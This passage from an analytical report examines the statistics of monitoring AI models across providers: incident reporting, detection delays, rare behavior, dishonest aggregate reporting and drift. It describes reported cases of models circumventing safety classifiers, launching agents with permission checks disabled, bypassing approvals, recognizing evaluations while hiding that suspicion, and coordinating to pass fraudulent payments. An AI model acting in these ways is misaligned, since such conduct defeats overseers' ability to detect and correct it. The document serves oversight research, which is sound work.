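expected reports = N × r × d × q

Here N is the number of tasks the agents perform, r is the share that go wrong, d is the share of those failures the provider detects, and q is the share of detected failures it reports. Suppose five providers each have agents performing 5 million tasks a month, and two tasks in a million go wrong. If the providers detect 20% of the failures and report all they detect, each files about two reports a month, or ten in all.

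Suppose all five improve their monitoring and detect 40% of incidents. The total rises to 20. If the true average were still ten, chance would produce 20 or more in only about 0.3% of months, so the rise would look like strong evidence of a change even though the models were behaving exactly as before. This could happen soon, since six companies have promised to form monitoring teams by December 31 and may all start finding more incidents in early 2027.

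**Thresholds remove most of the evidence.** Suppose a model misbehaves 100,000 times a month, mostly in trivial ways, and one case in 100,000 is serious enough to report. If the misbehavior doubles, the number of reports rises from an average of one a month to two. Each month then adds

2 × log(2) − 1 ≈ 0.39 nats

to a CUSUM. With one false alarm in 1,000 days, the first-order delay is about nine months. A provider that checked just 1% of the model's conversations would see its daily count rise from about 33 cases to 67, and would notice on the first day.

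This calculation assumes that mild and serious misbehavior increase together. When they don't, incident reports can be the better source. A failure that occurs once in a billion conversations will be missing from almost any sample, but a victim may report it.

Late reports also make simultaneous events look separate. Suppose reports arrive between five and 90 days after an event, with every delay equally likely. Reports of two incidents that happen on the same day will then arrive an average of 28 days apart. A recipient has to sort reports by event date and wait about three months for the record of any given week to be reasonably complete.

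All these problems are worse in public databases. These rely mainly on media reports, as the Federation of American Scientists also notes, so their counts depend on what journalists find interesting. Incident reports are still more detailed than weekly percentages, because they can describe exactly what an agent did.

### A minimal common report

A short report in a fixed format could supply the missing numbers. Each provider would file it every week, whether or not anything had gone wrong. For the refusal example, provider A's report might look like this:

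| Item | Example | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Model and dated version | Model A, version of March 3 | Separating new releases from unannounced changes |
| Behavior and definition used | Refusal, definition 2 | Comparing companies that count in the same way |
| Conversations checked | 10,000 | Turning the count into a rate |
| Cases found | 600, compared with 400 last week | Detecting a change |
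| Changes to filters, sampling or classifier | None | Ruling out changes in measurement |
| Incidents and near misses, with dates of event and detection | None | Telling a quiet week from a missing report |

With five such reports, the recipient would see all five rates rise from 4% to 6% within a week. She could run the pooled CUSUM described earlier and then look at each provider separately. She would not know the cause, but she could use the entries on versions and filters to decide which companies to ask first.

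A report of zero cases is also useful, but only if it includes how many conversations the provider checked. When a provider checks 10,000 conversations at random and finds no cases, the true rate is probably below 3 in 10,000, because a higher rate would produce at least one case more than 95% of the time. To rule out a rate of one in a million with the same confidence, the provider would have to check about 3 million conversations.

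AI incident reports could define behaviors the way cybersecurity reports define attacks. CISA's expanded reporting form includes details from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog that gives each known attack technique a standard name and number, so two victims who describe the same technique differently can enter the same code. AI companies would need a similar catalog of behaviors, but progress on even the basic terms has been slow. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), there was still no consensus definition of an AI incident in July 2025.

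Authorities could adopt a common format without merging their systems. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology has proposed a federated and standardized approach to incident reporting. Under this approach, California, New York and the EU could keep their own thresholds and deadlines for serious incidents but ask for the same basic items in the same order. NIST lists information sharing among its areas for future work in *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which announces the findings of a workshop with more than 400 participants.

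Confidentiality would be harder to arrange. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies anonymize and aggregate their reports, so that they aren't punished for discovering problems. But if a provider gets a new random label every week, nobody can follow its model over time. A permanent code name would solve that, but with only five providers, the first report after a well-publicized release would probably reveal which company it belonged to. The companies could leave out the version dates, but the recipient would then lose the easiest way to recognize an ordinary update.

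In practice, providers might therefore report refusal rates under their own names and use secure aggregation for the more sensitive counts of misuse. The recipient could be a regulator, a shared auditor or the planned standards body. A regulator could require every company to take part, which matters because a missing provider could be the one whose numbers changed. Companies might be more candid with a body they run themselves, but that body would depend on their continued cooperation and might not warn anyone else.

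## What this monitoring would miss

A monitor would miss some synchronized shifts even with weekly reports from all five providers and a full panel of probes. Simple arithmetic gives the size of several of these gaps, and most have at least a partial remedy.

### Rare behavior

If a model does something in a fraction p of conversations, the chance that none of n random conversations shows it is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that could plausibly stay hidden, set this chance to 5%:

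(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × log(1 − p) ≈ −3

For small p, log(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n conversations without a case, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Drug safety specialists use the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

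Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in one of every 100,000 conversations. The table compares a tester who writes 1,000 new, realistic probes every day with providers that together log 100 million conversations a day.

| | 1,000 daily probes | 100 million logged conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cases per day | 0.01 | 1,000 |
| Highest plausible rate after a day with no cases | 3 in 1,000 | 3 in 100 million |
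| Expected cases per day if the rate doubles | 0.02 | 2,000 |

The tester expects 3.65 cases a year, or 7.3 if the rate doubles. If the rate stays the same, chance still produces seven or more cases in about 8% of years, so a full year of probes would give only weak evidence of a doubling. In the logs, chance makes the daily count vary by only about 32, so a doubling would be clear on the first day.

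Repeating the same 1,000 probes can be much worse than writing new ones. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 produces the advice every time, and no other prompt does. A fixed set of 1,000 has only a 1% chance of containing such a prompt, however often the tester repeats it. With 1,000 new probes every day, she would have a 97% chance of finding one within a year. This is another reason to combine frozen prompts with new ones.

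*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a method for predicting rare behaviors from a small test. It uses each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the prompt produces the behavior in question. The highest probabilities in a set of prompts rise predictably as the set grows, so a tester can forecast how high they would be in a larger set. The paper's forecasts worked for up to about 1,000 times as many queries as were tested. To forecast behavior across 100 million conversations, a tester would therefore need at least 100,000 prompts, and would have to repeat the work whenever the model changed.

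Logs have a different weakness, because they depend on a classifier to find the cases. Suppose the classifier catches every real case but also wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the other conversations. It flags about 11,000 conversations a day, of which only 1,000 are genuine. If the genuine cases double, the total rises by 9%, to 12,000. The total would also reach 12,000 if the rate of wrong flags rose from 1.0 to 1.1 in 10,000, perhaps because users started asking more questions about medicine.

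A second check can separate these explanations. If a person or a more accurate model reviews 1,000 of the flagged conversations each day, about 91 will normally be genuine. That number rises to 167 if the real cases have doubled and falls to 83 if only the wrong flags have increased.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the tests and risks of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, covers two versions of one model with different safeguards. It describes how monitoring of internal use caught the model working around safety classifiers and, very rarely, starting other agents with their permission checks turned off. Such events occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the responses Anthropic monitored. At a rate of 0.01%, a random sample of 4,100 sessions, the approximate size of Anthropic's automated audit, would have about a two-thirds chance of containing no cases. But the audit concentrated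 on tempting situations, and it also found the model bypassing approval steps. Targeted tests can therefore find rare behavior if someone thinks to look for it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability. OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with an earlier model in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. By the rule of three, a type of failure that never appeared in 54,000 tasks could still occur as often as about once in 18,000 tasks.

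A model might also deliberately keep its misbehavior rare so that a small test would not catch it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports a test of this ability in which models had to take a harmless action 1% of the time. They took the action only when the prompt gave them a source of randomness or told them how to create one. Otherwise, they never took it in 4,000 attempts.

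### Models that recognize a test

Probes show how a model behaves in ordinary use only if the model treats them like ordinary requests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. Their AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest did best. Because it asked directly, the paper treats these results as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted. The results also don't show whether models act on what they notice.

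*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) lists three kinds of clue that models mention in their reasoning: rigid formatting such as multiple choice, memories of a published test, and a context that suggests a test of a particular ability. Frozen public probes with one-word answers are easy to compare across companies, but they almost inevitably supply the first two clues because their format is rigid and they are public.

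Estimates of how often models recognize tests depend on the method. According to the news site Forkast, the evaluator Apollo Research found that 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned that the model might be in an alignment test, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo warned that the newer model may have been less aware of being tested, or its awareness may have been harder to see.

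A model's output can leave out much of what measurements of its internals reveal. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports results for individual turns in the company's audit conversations. In 6.5% of turns, the model's activations suggested that it suspected a test but its output did not. Another 0.8% showed suspicion only in the output, and 0.3% showed it in both. Someone who read only the output would therefore have missed about six of every seven turns with clear signs of suspicion.

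To measure how often Mythos 5 recognized tests, Anthropic used two methods that read the model's activations and a third in which it asked the model afterwards how likely it was that the conversation had been a test. All three showed high rates of recognition, but they agreed only weakly on which conversations raised suspicion. Scenarios based on real coding sessions raised the least suspicion, but by two of the three measures they still raised more than actual use did. In one invented scenario, a pharmacy system was about to dispense warfarin, a blood thinner, at ten times the normal dose. The model called this "a classic agentic safety test" in its reasoning and considered what the correct behavior for the test would be.

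There is less evidence that recognizing a test changes what models do. Anthropic suppressed three internal signals linked to this recognition, and suppressing one of them clearly increased misbehavior in the audit. But suppressing some unrelated signals as a control had effects of similar size, so this is weak evidence. Anthropic also reports only modest effects for Claude Sonnet 5, although that model mentioned being tested significantly more often than its predecessors. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls test recognition "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument", but cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested.

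A model can also look worse than it is when it recognizes that a situation is fake. In some conversations where Mythos 5.1 took an unauthorized action, Anthropic found internal signs that the model considered the situation fake.

Evaluators nevertheless take the problem seriously. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognize the test. After examining GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, warned that much better behavior from future models could be a reason for more concern, because the models might have learned to avoid detection. It added that ordinary pre-release tests cannot settle this without deep access to a company's internal systems.

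A cross-provider monitor could miss a shared change if every provider's model recognizes most of the probes and responds to them as before. Suppose each of the five models recognizes 90% of the probes and continues to refuse 4% of those, while its refusal rate on the remaining probes and in ordinary use rises to 6%. The measured rate then rises only to 4.2%. Even with a CUSUM designed for exactly that rise, the first-order detection delay grows from 13 days to more than three years for one provider, and from 2.7 days to about eight months for all five together.

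Adding more providers would not remove the distortion, because all of their models may recognize the probes from the same clues. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found test recognition among 37 open models from seven families, so it is not limited to one company. Flat results from five providers would look like strong confirmation that nothing had changed. No published case appears to show recognition hiding a synchronized shift, and recognition probably matters less for routine medical questions than for tests of dangerous behavior.

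The best remedy is to compare the probe results with the logs. If refusals rise to 6% in the logs but stay at 4% in the probes, either users' questions have changed or the models are treating the probes differently from real requests. A provider can tell which by rerunning a sample of real requests. The tester can also ask the models which probes look like tests, as Li and colleagues did with transcripts, and replace the most obvious ones.

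### Wrong and dishonest reports

Logs help only if providers report them correctly. *Missing data as data*, which applies the rule of three to very large datasets, notes that a count of zero is strong evidence only if the reports are truthful. Secure aggregation makes false reports harder to notice because nobody sees the individual counts.

Suppose five providers each check 10,000 conversations a week and normally find 400 refusals, for a total of 2,000. One week, all five find 600, but the fifth provider submits −400, by mistake or on purpose. If sums wrap around at 100,000, its submission becomes 99,600. Adding the other four providers' 2,400 refusals gives 102,000, which wraps around to the usual 2,000. The monitoring therefore raises no alarm, although refusals have risen by half at every provider.

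Range checks like those in *Prio* limit how much a provider can distort the total. The table shows how far the fifth provider could still lower the total from its correct value of 3,000 with these checks in place.

| Permitted range | Lowest possible submission | Resulting total |
|---|---|---|
| No check | −400 or lower | 2,000 or lower |
| 0 to 10,000 | 0 | 2,400 |
| 300 to 700 | 300 | 2,700 |

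The narrowest range protects best against false counts, but it would also reject an honest report of 1,400 refusals, which is the kind of change a monitor should find. A range of 0 to 10,000 is safer because it excludes only impossible counts and still leaves the total well above normal.

These checks need not reduce privacy. *Samplable Anonymous Aggregation for Private Federated Data Analysis* (2023) points out that the servers learn only that a number is valid, which is always true of an honest participant's number. The security of such a system still needs careful review. *Armadillo* (2025), which describes a single-server system for checking contributions, notes that two earlier systems claimed to protect privacy against a dishonest server but gave no formal proof.

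No range check can detect a provider that reports 400 refusals when it had 600. An auditor with access to the logs can draw a random sample from all the provider's conversations and reclassify it. A sample of 1,400 would usually distinguish a rate of 6% from one of 4%, as calculated earlier. A sample of 10,000 would leave almost no doubt, because she would expect 600 refusals instead of 400.

The auditor also needs to know what the provider submitted, so each provider should keep a signed copy of its weekly count. The audit would still be necessary with an enclave, because an enclave certifies which code ran but not whether the provider included all its conversations.

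Outside probes are an easier check. If one provider's weekly refusals on the probes jump from 56 to 84 while its reported count stays at 400, the recipient should ask why. The mismatch doesn't prove dishonesty, since users may have asked different questions that week. The recipient also needs each provider's count to make this comparison. If four providers truthfully submit 600 and the fifth falsely submits 400, the total of 2,800 looks unremarkable. Probes also can't verify figures that exist only in the logs.

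### Behavior nobody defined

A monitor that counts refusals will not detect that models have started recommending unsafe investments. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) defines a general version of this problem, in which a system is failing but every measurement in use looks normal. Of 36 verifiable public incidents Bajaj examined, 53% were of this kind. The 36 incidents came from sources such as court documents and company reports, so they are not a random sample, and the best-hidden failures may never become public.

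Bajaj also cites a system whose accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five checks while the variety of its outputs fell by a factor of 6.5. A monitor that tracked only accuracy would have missed the change. Someone with the raw outputs could have found it by measuring their variety, but some failures don't show up in any signal available to the monitor.

For failures that do leave a trace, the tester should keep every raw answer. If someone later thinks of a new behavior to measure, the tester can score last year's answers to find out when it began. She can also run the general two-sample tests described earlier, which need no definition of the behavior, and read a sample of answers whenever several models change together. Providers can group their conversations by topic to look for new patterns, but they may have deleted the older conversations by the time they know what to count.

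### Drift that becomes the baseline

Suppose refusal rates at all five providers rise by 0.05 percentage points a week, from 4% to 6% over 40 weeks. A monitor that compares each week with the previous four will probably never detect the rise. In week 40, each provider has about 84 refusals in 1,400 probes, compared with an average of about 82 in the previous four weeks. Chance alone makes the weekly count vary by about nine.

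Against the original baseline of 56, the same 84 refusals have a p-value of about 0.0002. The tester should therefore also keep a fixed baseline and compare new results against it every few months.

New releases make gradual changes harder to detect, because each version needs its own reference period. If every release raises refusals slightly and also resets the baseline, a large change can build up without triggering an alarm. The changes in Parikh's "right?" test built up over several years of releases. Comparing each version with both its predecessor and the oldest version on record would reveal such a trend, but not whether it was deliberate.

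### Models outside the panel

Anyone can download an open-weight model, alter it and run it on private servers. Outsiders can't probe that private copy, and the company that developed the model receives no logs from it. A tester can examine the published weights, but not the private changes. If a new attack worked on both commercial models and private copies, the monitoring would cover only the commercial models.

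This monitoring would also miss unreleased models. According to OpenAI, its staff used GPT-6 Astra internally before its release, at first under restrictions and with automated monitoring that could alert people to stop its work. During that time, outside testers with ordinary customer accounts could not have included it in a panel. Yet some of the scenarios that most concern Anthropic involve internal use, such as a model tampering with its own safeguards or with the training of its successor. Providers could narrow this gap by running the shared probes on their internal models and including the results in their weekly reports. The recipient would still depend on the providers to list all those models and report any incidents involving them.

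Coverage can be thin even for models on the panel. Anthropic's audit is mostly in English and has limited coverage of very long conversations, and Anthropic writes in it that "full coverage is impossible." Suppose refusals double from 4% to 8% in a language that makes up 2% of conversations. The overall rate would rise only to 4.08%, a change too small to detect in a weekly sample of 10,000 conversations. Counting that language separately would show about 16 refusals instead of 8. If the refusal rate hadn't changed, a count that high would occur in less than 1% of weeks.

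### Coordination at fixed rates

Two models' behavior can become correlated while each model's own rates stay the same. Suppose a bank has models from providers A and B review every payment, and a payment goes through only if both approve it. Each model wrongly approves 10% of fraudulent payments. At first their mistakes are independent, but later both models approve the same fraudulent payments. The table shows what happens to 1,000 fraudulent payments.

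| Result | Independent mistakes | Same mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both approve | 10 | 100 |
| Only A approves | 90 | 0 |
| Only B approves | 90 | 0 |
| Neither approves | 810 | 900 |

Each model approves 100 fraudulent payments in both cases, so neither provider would see a change in its average, even though ten times as many get through. The models may be coordinating, or shared training data may have given both the same weakness.

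The correlation tests described earlier would probably miss this in the providers' overall counts, because one bank's payments make up a tiny share of all conversations. The bank could find it in its own records. A tester could also send the same 200 invented fraudulent payments to both models. She would expect about two payments to get approval from both models if their mistakes were independent, and about 20 if their mistakes were the same.

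Even testing every pair of models can miss a dependence among three. Suppose A and B each approve half of all requests, independently of each other, and C approves only when A and B give the same answer. C then also approves half of the requests, and no pair of models is correlated, yet anyone who knows two of the answers can work out the third. To detect this, a tester has to look at all three answers together. The number of approvals is always one or three. If the three models were independent, the chance of ten requests in a row fitting that pattern would be 1 in 1,024.

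A monitor of five providers would have to examine ten pairs, ten groups of three, five groups of four and the full group of five for each behavior it tracks. If the models coordinate only while they work on a shared task, probes sent to each one separately will not detect the coordination, however the tester groups the answers.
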